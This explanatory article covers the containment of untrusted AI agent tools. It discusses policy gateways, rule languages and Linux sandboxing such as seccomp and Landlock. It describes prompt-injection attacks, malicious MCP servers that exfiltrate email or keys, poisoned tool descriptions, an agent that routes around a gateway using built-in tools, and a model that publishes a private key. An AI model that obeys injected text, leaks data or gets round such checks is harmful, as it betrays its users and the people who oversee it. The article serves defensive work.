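# Containing untrusted agent tools without changing their code: policy monitors, operating-system sandboxes, containers and capability systems

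## What a tool process can do and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to tools, which are ordinary programs such as file editors, web fetchers and database clients. The model chooses a tool and its inputs, and the tool then runs on a real machine, using that machine's files and network connections. Containing a tool means limiting what it can do there. Operating systems could contain programs long before language models existed, and much of the current work on agents reuses those methods. Agents differ from earlier programs in that a model picks the actions, text from strangers can mislead the model, and the tools come from thousands of developers the user doesn't know.

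### The path of a tool call

A developer might ask a coding agent whether a patch (a proposed change to a project's source code) is safe to accept. The agent has a patch-checking tool that applies the patch to the files in the project's directory, downloads missing libraries from a package host, runs the project's tests and returns a short report.

The model cannot start this tool itself. It can only produce structured text, often in JSON format, containing the tool's name and a value for each argument, in this case the project path and the patch. An interpreter inside the agent program reads that text and makes the call. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that this interpreter is a regular, deterministic program. That makes it a natural place for a rule, since it can apply the rule every time and a model can't be relied on to do so.

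The interpreter and the tool need a common message format, usually MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The interpreter connects to a tool server, a process that offers one or more tools. The two main kinds of request are list and call. The server answers a list request with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. A call request contains one tool's name and the argument values, and the server returns a result, often plain text. The agent program adds the result to the model's next input, and the model either requests another call or writes its answer to the user. The protocol has had no sessions since its revision of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs to keep state between calls therefore returns an identifier, which the model passes back later as an ordinary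 argument.

Inside the server, the request turns into system calls. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes it as the only legal crossing between a user's programs and the kernel. The patch checker opens source files, starts a compiler and a test runner, and connects to the package host. Each step takes at least one system call. The kernel checks each call against the rights of the user account and carries it out if those rights suffice. Nothing happens to a file or leaves the machine before this check. The test runner also executes the patched project itself, so some of the code that runs on the tool's behalf was never seen by the tool's author.

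### Whose rights the tool has

MCP has two standard transports, the standard streams of a subprocess and HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). With the first, the agent program launches the server on the user's machine, and the server normally runs under the same account as the agent. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that many MCP servers run this way and so have the agent's operating-system privileges with no isolation. Rights that a program has only because of the user it runs as are called ambient authority. The patch checker needs one project directory, but the kernel will also let it open the developer's mail, browser profile and private keys.

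An approval prompt does not change this. It asks the user whether the call may go ahead but does not limit the process that then runs. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how local servers disclose files, notes that in typical deployments the prompt does not restrict which files the server can open, and neither does running the server as a separate process unless somebody adds a sandbox policy. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that servers run with the client's privileges, and it recommends but does not require a sandbox with minimal default rights. It does require consent before a one-click installation, but *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP defences, finds that host applications often relaunch every registered server at system startup without asking again.

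The user can't rely on the tool's description either, because nothing in the protocol ties it to the code. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described as writing content to a file. The tool does that, but it also records the operation's name and the content's size in a metrics module, and the description doesn't mention this. Such recording hardly matters for an open-source project but may be a leak for a closed one. The mismatch need not be malicious. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) allows for documentation drift, in which the code changes and nobody updates the description.

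Servers can add annotations, optional fields that describe a tool's behaviour, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 local servers at random from a registry census of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of tools omitted the safety annotations. The figure was 41.5% for a hand-picked set of servers, which suggests that studies of popular servers underestimate how often other servers omit these annotations.

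An accurate description can also go out of date after the user approves the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, observes that clients have no built-in way to verify that a tool's definition, code or behaviour is still what the user approved. The tool definition in the July revision still has no field for a signature or a hash.

### Remote tools

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the agent program reaches it over HTTP. A sandbox on the user's machine cannot restrict the server's system calls, because they go to a different kernel. The user can only decide which data and credentials to send and how far to trust the reply. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites a bug in the MCP service of Asana, a work-management company, that exposed data across customer accounts. No confinement on a customer's laptop could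 have helped, because the bug was in Asana's service.

The operator of a remote server can also change a tool at any moment. *Why MCP security is different* says that local packages change only when the user installs an update, but *MCP-38* lists servers that load code while they run and so change their behaviour without a new version of the main package. The user's own kernel can still check what a local process does, whatever code it loads.

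Adam and colleagues propose extending guarantees to remote servers through remote attestation, in which a machine proves which program it is running. This requires the server operator's cooperation. Many tools are also partly local and partly remote. A local map server, for instance, runs on the user's machine but queries a service elsewhere, so the user can confine the local process but not the service.

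### Three sources of harm

Some tools are malicious. Errico and colleagues report an unofficial server for Postmark, an email delivery service, that silently sent attackers a blind copy of every outgoing email. Bühler and colleagues reproduce the code of a Google Maps server that looks harmless but replaces the map service's address with another when it runs. Being listed in the MCP registry is not evidence that a server is safe, because publishers must prove only that they control a repository or domain, and no code review is required.

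Other tools are written in good faith but have flaws. The package mcp-remote had been downloaded more than 437,000 times when its users learned that a malicious server they connected to could execute code on their machines. Once an attacker exploits such a flaw, the process does what the attacker wants, whatever its author intended. Flaws can also do damage without an attacker, and the protocol's security guidance lists irrecoverable data loss from bugs in legitimate servers as a risk.

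The remaining source is a correct, non-malicious tool that receives harmful arguments from a misled agent. The most common cause is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a web page, ticket or email as an instruction. Errico and colleagues imagine a support ticket that asks for all available logs "to help debug my issue" and gives an upload address. An agent can also make harmful calls without prompt injection. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, copy a configuration file with a private key into a new project and then publish the whole project when asked. Each call was reasonable on its own, and both tools worked as documented.

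These sources call for different remedies, and the published threat models cover different ones. Bühler and colleagues assume an adversary who controls one or more servers. Adam and colleagues assume a negligent or confused developer and a model that may misbehave. *My Credentials, Please* assumes an adversary who can influence only an argument, not the server's code. A check on the call message can catch a harmful argument, but not a malicious tool's hidden side effect, which does not appear in the message. For example, the message that triggers the Postmark server's blind copies is an ordinary request to send an email.

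A user who cannot tell in advance whether a problem will come from the model's choices or the tool's code has to treat both as untrusted. The user must still trust the policy, the component that enforces it, and whatever that component runs on, usually the kernel and the hardware. These form the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold.

### The reference monitor

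The usual standard for an enforcing component is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized references. One can picture the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (a file, say) and entries such as "read" or "write". The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

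- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

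Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source, so it is much further from being verifiable, and most of the controls available for agent tools depend on it.

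Recent monitors for agents also have trouble with the list. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system with a gateway for tool calls. Its author first claimed 100% mediation across 123 paths from agent to system, then rebuilt the test, found that 43 of 59 paths passed through a check, and withdrew the claim. Complete mediation held for the tool calls, but six paths at the system-call level were still open. *Kairos* (2026) places a monitor on the host's input and output and invokes it on every event in both directions. It assumes the other two properties, so whoever builds the system has to ensure them, which is the hard part.

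Anderson's 1972 scheme was meant to limit each program to the references authorized for the user it runs for. An ordinary kernel already does roughly that for the patch checker, but this doesn't protect the private key, because the key belongs to the user. For agent tools, the row in the matrix has to represent the tool, or even the single call, rather than the user, and it has to grant fewer rights than the user has.

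Anderson was also sceptical of adding security to finished systems, and saw "little chance" of securing one by retrofit. This complaint concerned operating systems, so it does not rule out containing an unmodified tool, meaning one that runs as its author shipped it, with no change to source or binary. The programs running on top could be arbitrary, even hostile, and Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes the mechanism as a device for the "containment of programs in execution". The argument does require all control to lie outside the tool. A user may launch an unmodified tool inside a sandbox or give it a different directory to work in, as AgentBound does with its permission manifests. The scheme of Adam and colleagues falls outside the definition, since developers must build small sandboxes into their own code. Waiting for them to do so could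 take a long time, given that 37.5% of the servers in Afsar's sample never started.

### Four places for a check

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that where a system enforces access control determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

A check on the message sits between the agent program and the tool server. It can inspect the tool's name, the arguments and later the result, in terms the user would recognise, but it can't see what the server does after receiving the request. Even the request can be opaque, since an argument may be an identifier that only the server can interpret.

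The next place to check a tool is at its system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, enforces its rules there because an agent, however autonomous, still depends on system calls for files, network traffic and processes. The weakness of this approach is the semantic gap, the difference between what a monitor observes and what the action means for the task. Adam and colleagues give the example of the "write" call, which may put data into a file, a network connection or a channel to another process, depending on what the program opened earlier. Some harmful behaviour also needs no system call while it does damage, such as a loop of pure arithmetic, which can occupy a processor indefinitely.

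The user can decide beforehand which directories, network routes and credentials exist for the process, and how much memory it gets, instead of judging its requests one at a time. A process cannot open a key file that is absent from its view of the file system. Adam and colleagues object that such environments confine useful effects along with harmful ones, and that a fixed policy for a whole server adapts badly when the task changes.

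The outermost place to check a tool is the machine boundary. A virtual machine gives the tool its own kernel, so a fault in that kernel does not necessarily endanger the host. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) reports that virtual machines provide strong hardware-level isolation but no fine-grained control over tool calls inside the machine. The boundary does not protect the project directory if it is inside the virtual machine with the tool.

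### Seven things the patch checker might do

Suppose now that the patch checker is a local, unmodified tool that does its job and may also do one of the following. Any of the three sources of harm could cause the additional behavior.

| Behaviour | What happens | Honest action it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a private key | The process opens a key file in the developer's home directory | Opening a source file |
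| Sends data to an unknown host | The process connects to an address with no role in the task | Connecting to the package host |
| Sends data to an approved host | The process puts private data into a request to the package host | Downloading a library |
| Deletes a system file | The process removes a file that the operating system needs | Removing its own temporary files |
| Alters a project file it may write | The process changes source code or a test beyond what the patch contains | Applying the patch |
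| Exhausts memory or processors | The process allocates memory or starts work without end | Running a large test suite |
| Returns text that misleads the model | The report is false or contains instructions | Returning a true report |

Without added controls, ordinary file permissions reliably prevent only one of these actions, deleting a system file, and only if the developer's account lacks administrative rights. The account is allowed to read the key and contact any host on the internet.

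A rule that names resources can separate some of these behaviours from legitimate work. The patch checker doesn't need the key, the unknown host or the system file, so a policy can omit them from what it allows. Protection then depends largely on how carefully someone wrote the policy. If it allows access to the whole home directory for convenience, it also exposes the key, whatever mechanism enforces it. Preventing resource exhaustion requires a limit on the amount used, and a limit low enough to stop a runaway process may also stop a large but legitimate test suite.

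Misuse of an approved host or a writable project file is harder to detect, because a legitimate tool uses the same resource in the same way and only the content differs. The Postmark server is a real example of misuse of an approved host. It added a blind-copy recipient to messages it was supposed to send, through the mail service it was supposed to use.

It is even harder to decide where to check for misleading text, because the tool returns it through the same channel as honest answers. The damage comes later, when the model acts on the text, possibly through a second tool that has nothing wrong with it. Bühler and colleagues count such an attack only if it ends in access to files, the network or another system resource, and exclude attacks that change only the model's reasoning or output.

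## Checking the tool call before it reaches the tool

MCP does not check whether an agent may make a particular call before the server carries it out. Microsoft says it built the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), an open-source project that was in public preview in April 2026, to fill this gap. Docker has added its own rules to a gateway for MCP traffic. Both products put a proxy between the agent program and the tool server. The proxy passes on only the requests that the policy allows, so the tool's code does not have to change.

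### From request to verdict

The proxy first has to determine what the agent is requesting. Under the July revision of MCP, a call request over HTTP includes the method, `tools/call`, and the tool's name in both its headers and its body. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, points out that this lets a gateway route calls without parsing the body. The proxy still has to parse the body to apply rules about the call's arguments.

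According to Microsoft's *Supplemental*, a guide to AGT's policies for MCP, the proxy searches each call's arguments for dangerous patterns, applies a rate limit if the user has set one, and goes through the policy's rules in order until one matches. It then logs the decision and forwards or refuses the call. A draft specification for the toolkit's gateway, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), sets a stricter order of checks, with denied tools first, then allowed tools, then tools that need a person's approval, and finally the rate limit. If a tool needs approval and nobody has set up a way to ask for it, the gateway refuses the call.

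Docker's rules use Cedar, a general language for access policies. A rule for the patch checker might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == MCP::Action::"invokeTool", resource)
when {
  resource in MCP::Server::"patch-tools" &&
  resource.name == "check_patch" &&
  context has args &&
  context.args has project &&
  context.args.project == "/home/dev/webshop"
};
```

Suppose the agent calls `check_patch` with the project `/home/dev/webshop` and a patch. The server, tool name and project all match the rule, so the gateway forwards the call. Later, a web page misleads the agent into calling the same tool on `/home/dev/.ssh`, where developers usually keep their private keys. The project no longer matches and no other rule permits the call, so the gateway blocks it before it reaches the tool.

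Docker's *MCP policy reference* notes that a rule that gives only a tool name applies to every server offering a tool of that name, which is why the example also names the server. A rule that depends on an argument doesn't match a call that leaves the argument out. If the rule is a permit, the gateway refuses the call, but a prohibition that doesn't match blocks nothing, so a list of permitted calls is safer than a list of forbidden ones. The gateway also compares only text, so it cannot tell which file a path will lead to when the tool opens it, for instance if a directory inside the project is a link to somewhere else.

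The two products also differ in what happens when nobody has written any rules. If an organization has activated policy enforcement for a user, Docker's gateway refuses that user's governed requests by default. It permits all MCP activity for everyone else. AGT allows every action if no policy is loaded. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who installs the toolkit, forgets the policy files and sees a dashboard that shows the agent as governed. AGT does refuse an action if an error occurs during evaluation.

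### Messages that pass unchecked

A tool call is only one kind of MCP message. Servers can also offer resources, which are pieces of data with an address, and prompts, which are text templates.

| Message | Microsoft's proxy | Docker's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | Checks it | Checks it |
| Read a resource | Passes it unchanged | Checks it |
| Fetch a prompt | Passes it unchanged | Checks it |
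| List tools or resources | Passes it unchanged | Applies no policy |
| Subscribe to a resource | Passes it unchanged | Applies no policy |

Docker's policies also cover calls to the gateway's own built-in tools and the registration of new servers. A registration rule affects only future registrations, so to withdraw a server that developers already use, an administrator must also forbid its calls, resource reads and prompts.

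Neither policy covers tool listings, so the model may read the name and description of a tool it is not allowed to call. A malicious server can put instructions to the model in that description. AGT has a separate scanner for this, which searches tool definitions for invisible characters, embedded commands and names that closely resemble those of other servers' tools. It also stores a hash of each description and argument schema and raises an alert when either changes. The hash doesn't cover the server's code, so a change in the server's behaviour alone raises no alert.

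Some actions never become MCP messages. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested two agent programs whose own shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside an external gateway. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request. Such a gateway fails Anderson's standard for a reference monitor because the agent does not always invoke it. Whoever deploys the gateway has to disable the overlapping built-in tools.

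### Annotations and approvals

MCP's annotations seem to make it possible to write one rule for all harmless tools instead of a separate rule for each. A server can use them to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. Docker's rules can refer to these annotations, and one of its sample policies permits every read-only tool on an approved server.

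These annotations come from the server, however. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, gives the example of a server that declares a tool read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. One of MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, had already asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let clients decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

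By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may modify and destroy things. A policy that requires confirmation before any tool that isn't read-only therefore applies to every unannotated tool, and most tools in Afsar's random sample lacked safety annotations. A dishonest server can avoid the confirmation by falsely marking its tool as read-only. Such a policy makes sense for a company's own servers, whose developers it can hold to account, but offers little protection against a stranger's server.

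The confirmation step has weaknesses too. When a Docker rule requires approval, the gateway sends a question to the client session that made the request. If the answer is yes, the gateway evaluates the request again, using a digest that ties the answer to that one request. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the question names the server and the reason for asking but omits the raw arguments, so somebody approving an expense might not see the amount. An autonomous client can also answer the question itself, so Docker recommends prohibiting operations that must never run.

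Other designs give the reviewer more information. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that suspends the agent and shows a person the tool's name, all the arguments and the reasons for suspicion. This helps only if the person reads them. Errico (2026) notes in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* that agents can make hundreds of calls a minute and that overloaded reviewers start approving everything. Approval is best kept for rare calls where a mistake would be serious.

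### Scanning arguments and replies

A gateway can also search for suspicious content instead of applying a rule written for a particular tool. AEGIS checks all the text in a call's arguments against 22 patterns, including ones for database attacks and paths to well-known secret files. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers assembled from known techniques. It also flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants, so the perfect score may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

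The tool's reply also passes through the gateway. Microsoft's draft specification requires the gateway to scan every reply for markers that imitate system messages, phrases telling the model to ignore its instructions, passwords, personal data, and web addresses that seem to contain secrets. By default the gateway blocks a suspicious reply, but an administrator can have it remove the offending parts or only log them. Microsoft says in its announcement of AGT that this inspection catches poisoned replies at the boundary, but acknowledges in its list of limitations that AGT does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning.

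Several published tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the benchmark's own results for 76 tasks. In those results, a classifier that looks for injected instructions lowered the attack success rate from 45.7% to 7.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by more than a third, from 67.1% to 42.1%, which makes the defence hard to keep in use.

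*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a much smaller trial of another scanner, part of the LlamaFirewall package. The 12 runs with the scanner matched the 12 without it in every action and outcome. In each set, four of the six attacked runs ended in an unauthorized transfer, and in the other two the agent never read the planted text. The trial shows that a scanner can be in place without having any effect, but it covered only three tasks, far too few to estimate a rate.

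Because the scanner looks for suspicious wording, even a much better version would miss a false report that contains none, such as a patch checker's claim that all tests passed.

### Two rule languages

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that can express more than a list of tools and paths. Each rule has three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. The system attaches to the agent program's main loop and can intervene before an action, after its result or at the end of the task.

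Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code and report that these intercepted over 90% of unsafe executions. They based the rules on descriptions of those same risks, so this result mainly shows what the rule language can express. OpenAI's o1 model, given a tenth of the cases as examples, generated rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule fires. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, does the opposite and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each of its rules contains:

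- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid";
- the name of one tool;
- conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern;
- a fallback for blocked calls, which ends the run, asks the user or returns a message to the agent.

Progent checks each call against the rules for that tool, starting with the "forbid" rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions all hold. If it blocks the call, it usually returns a message that explains the refusal and instructs the agent to continue the user's task in another way, so a blocked call need not end the task.

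Writing such rules for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as tool results arrive. An attacker's text in those results could influence the changes. Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the change is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

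In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes an expansion that allows reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack posts only to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that drafts the policy, permission to send email would be another expansion, which cannot take effect without approval.

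### Results on AgentDojo

In their revised paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent and the policy-writing model were both GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, and zero when a careful person reviewed the policies. The reviewer's workload was small because 6% of policy updates were expansions. The researchers left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel rather than another, because no rule about permitted calls could distinguish between the hotels.

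Progent maintained utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, both with and without an attack. When Shi and colleagues tried other models as the agent, utility stayed level or fell marginally without an attack and rose under attack. Some of those models were already less vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of only 6.8% without a defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

Other gates have more clearly reduced utility. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that compiles written policies into checks on calls. On one AgentDojo suite, no attack succeeded against it, but utility fell by 8.3 percentage points from 79.2%. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the task begins and removes the rest, reduced utility by 20.8 points on the same suite and still let 11.8% of attacks through. But in the recalculation over 76 tasks, the same kind of tool selection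 cut the attack success rate to 6.5% with no loss of utility. The loss evidently depends on the tasks and the model.

In Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, a gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a first-time recipient, because a rule based on known recipients will always have trouble with new ones.

### Misled agents and malicious tools

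We can learn little about malicious tools from these figures. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* that AgentDojo's attacks induce the agent to misuse ordinary tools. The payment tool only pays the recipient given in the call, so a gateway that blocks the call prevents all of the harm. A check on calls works best in this situation.

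Two other benchmarks come closer to testing a malicious tool. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a distinctly named harmful tool, and MCPTox hides an instruction in the description of a tool with a neutral name. Progent lowered the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. However, an attack in that benchmark succeeds when the agent calls the harmful tool, so the defence only has to prevent that call. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

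Tool names also affect benchmark scores. When Karamchandani and colleagues gave the harmful tools in Agent Security Bench neutral names, the attack success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and by 13.21 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A real attacker is unlikely to choose an alarming name, so the original scores probably make agents look safer than they are.

None of these three benchmarks tests the case of the Postmark server, where the agent is right to call the tool and the tool does its job while also doing something harmful. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is good evidence that a gateway can restrain a misled agent, but no evidence that it can restrain such a server.

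### What happens after the call

The gateway can check only MCP messages. In the earlier example, it forwarded a call to `check_patch` for the right project. If the patch checker then opens the developer's private key and sends it to an unknown host, neither step is an MCP message, so the gateway receives only the final report. A stricter rule would not help, because the user wanted the call.

The same holds for most of what the patch checker might do. For instance, the gateway can limit the number of calls, but a single call may use up all the memory. AGT's log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but does not verify what happened afterwards.

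A product called a sandbox may confine an agent but not all of its tools. Docker runs agents in virtual machines and connects them to tools through its gateway, but its *MCP gateway* documentation warns that local servers using standard streams run on the host, outside the sandbox's isolation. These servers have whatever rights the host gives them, though administrators can forbid their registration. Microsoft describes AGT as application-layer middleware and recommends using containers and network policies underneath it.

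AGT also judges each call separately, so an agent allowed to read a customer database and post on Slack can post the customer list there. Catching this requires a policy that takes earlier events into account, or a check on the content that leaves the machine.

### What only the gateway can see

The gateway receives information that is closer to the user's concerns than anything the kernel handles. Docker's reference includes a rule that permits the tool `approve_expense` only for amounts up to 500. The gateway can apply this rule because the call contains the tool's name and the amount. At the system-call level, approving 400 and approving 40,000 would look almost the same, as a process writing encrypted bytes to a network connection. A rule that lets a support chatbot refund small payments but not large ones should likewise be checked at the tool call.

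The gateway is also the user's main way to control a remote tool, because the request has to leave from the user's side. A policy can tie a server's name to one web address, restrict which tools the agent may call there, and limit the data in each argument.

A gateway can enforce this more firmly if it also holds the credentials. In Kodathala's design, the agent has only the name of a secret, such as a payment service's key, and the gateway supplies the key after authorizing the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway has no key, so the service can reject its call. Bypassing the gateway to use a local tool requires no key, because the process already has the user's rights.

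## Fixed kernel restrictions: seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt

A local tool has the user's rights because a new process inherits the rights and restrictions of the process that starts it. A launcher, a small program that starts other programs, can therefore give up rights before starting the tool. On Linux it can use seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which limits access to files, network ports and a few other resources. On macOS it can use a sandbox called Seatbelt. All three work without administrative rights or changes to the tool's code. The launcher fixes the rules before the tool starts running.

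### Starting a tool with fewer rights

A Linux launcher starts a tool in two steps. It first copies itself to create a child process, and the child then replaces its own code with the tool's through the system call `execve`. The child restricts itself between these steps, while it is still running the launcher's trusted code.

Salaün (2026), Landlock's maintainer, explains in *Landlock* that the restriction applies to every process the child later creates, and that no process can remove it. A restricted process can only add further limits. Child processes also inherit seccomp filters, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The patch checker's limits therefore also apply to the compiler and test runner it starts.

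Some programs run with their owner's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts them, so a restricted tool could regain rights by starting one. Seccomp and Landlock therefore require an unprivileged process to set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops the kernel from granting those extra rights. The flag also protects the privileged program. Salaün warns that such a program might otherwise run under restrictions it wasn't designed for, which an attacker could exploit.

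Landlock's file rules do not affect files opened before the rules took effect. The standard streams that carry a local tool server's MCP messages therefore keep working without a rule, but the launcher has to close any other open file that the tool should not have.

Code that runs before the restriction is in place is also unconfined. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar problem in its coding agent, Claude Code, where three reported vulnerabilities let project files take effect before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In the most direct case, a project's settings file defined a command that Claude Code ran at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the problem by leaving such files unread until the user accepts the prompt.

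### What a seccomp filter can read

Whenever a filtered process makes a system call, the kernel first runs the filter, a short program in a restricted instruction set called BPF. The filter's input includes the call's number and arguments, as well as the processor architecture. A filter should check the architecture first, because the same number can stand for different calls on different architectures.

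The filter returns a verdict. The possible verdicts, several of which the Linux kernel documentation sets out in detail, are to:

- allow the call, with or without a log entry;
- skip the call and return an error number to the process;
- skip the call and send the process a signal;
- end the thread or the whole process;
- notify another process, either a debugger or, through seccomp user notification, a supervisor that decides what happens.

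If a process has several filters, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest verdict.

The arguments reach the filter as raw numbers. Suppose the patch checker opens a source file for reading and then opens the developer's private key for reading. On an ordinary PC the filter receives roughly this, with made-up memory addresses:

| Input | Source file | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| Call number | 257 (`openat`) | 257 (`openat`) |
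| Starting directory | -100 (the current one) | -100 (the current one) |
| File name | 0x7ffd3a10 | 0x7ffd3b40 |
| Mode | 0 (read only) | 0 (read only) |

A seccomp filter receives the file name as a pointer, the address in the process's memory where the text begins. It has no instruction for reading that memory, so it can't distinguish the source file from the key. This limit is deliberate, because another thread of the process could replace the text after the filter had read it and before the kernel used it. The filter might then approve one file and the kernel open another.

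Filters work well when a system call's numeric arguments are enough to decide whether to allow it. A program creates a network connection in two steps, and the first, `socket`, takes the type of address as a plain number. A filter can therefore refuse every type except UNIX sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. The second step, `connect`, takes a pointer to the destination, so a filter can't allow the package host and refuse other hosts. Buffet (2024), in *[PATCH v2 1/6] landlock*, a proposal for finer network rules, recommends blocking socket creation where possible. For example, a program that doesn't need UDP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols, should not be able to create a UDP socket.

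A filter can also refuse calls that an ordinary tool has no reason to make, such as those that load code into the kernel. This reduces how much kernel code a hostile tool can reach and search for flaws.

### Landlock's path rules

Landlock can distinguish the source file from the key because it checks later than seccomp does. Landlock is part of a kernel framework called Linux Security Modules. The kernel calls the installed modules at many points, called hooks, where it is about to act on a file, process or connection, and any module can refuse the action. By the time the kernel reaches the hook for opening a file, it has copied the name out of the process's memory, followed any links and found the actual file. In *Landlock LSM*, Salaün (2026) contrasts this control over kernel objects with filtering call arguments, which he leaves to seccomp.

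A Landlock policy begins with a list of the actions it handles, such as reading or deleting a file. Landlock denies every action on this list unless a rule allows it, and with one exception it does not restrict actions missing from the list. A file rule names a directory and the actions allowed anywhere beneath it. When a process opens a file, Landlock checks the rules on that file and on each directory above it, and allows the access if these rules together permit it. The kernel's other checks still apply, so a Landlock rule never gives a process a right that the user lacks.

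Landlock records the result of the check with the open file. If the process later passes the open file to another process, the same limits apply, even if the recipient is not in a sandbox.

Several Landlock policies can apply to one process. If the agent program runs under Landlock and starts a launcher that adds a stricter policy for the patch checker, the checker's actions have to satisfy both policies. The kernel accepts up to 16 layers.

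Landlock denies moves and links between directories even if the policy doesn't list them, which is the exception mentioned above. Otherwise, a tool might make a file readable by moving it into a readable directory. A rule can allow these moves and links, but it cannot give the file more rights in its new location than it had in the old one.

Because rules only add access, a policy cannot allow a directory but exclude one file inside it. If a project contains a file of passwords, the launcher would have to write separate rules for everything else in the directory, or the developer would have to keep the passwords elsewhere. Salaün recommends placing rules on the most specific directories possible, such as a documents folder and a temporary folder instead of the whole home directory.

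### One policy for the patch checker

Suppose the patch checker should be able to read system libraries, write to the project folder and have no direct network access. In outline, the policy is:

```
Landlock: deny all file actions, TCP, UDP and outside UNIX sockets, except
    /usr                 read, execute
    /home/dev/webshop    read, write, create, delete, execute

seccomp: allow all system calls, except
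    socket               error, unless the type is UNIX
    io_uring_setup       error
```

A working version would need a few more entries, such as a temporary directory and some configuration files. The launcher applies the policy in this order:

1. It closes the files that the tool should not inherit and creates the child process.
2. The child sets `no_new_privs`.
3. The child applies the Landlock rules.
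4. The child loads the seccomp filter.
5. The child calls `execve` and becomes the patch checker.

If the patch checker now tries to open the developer's private key, Landlock finds no rule for the key or any directory above it, and the call fails with an ordinary "permission denied" error. Opening the key through a link inside the project also fails, because Landlock checks the file the link leads to, whereas the gateway in the previous section could compare only the text of the path. The patch checker also can't delete a file under `/usr`, even if the developer's account is allowed to.

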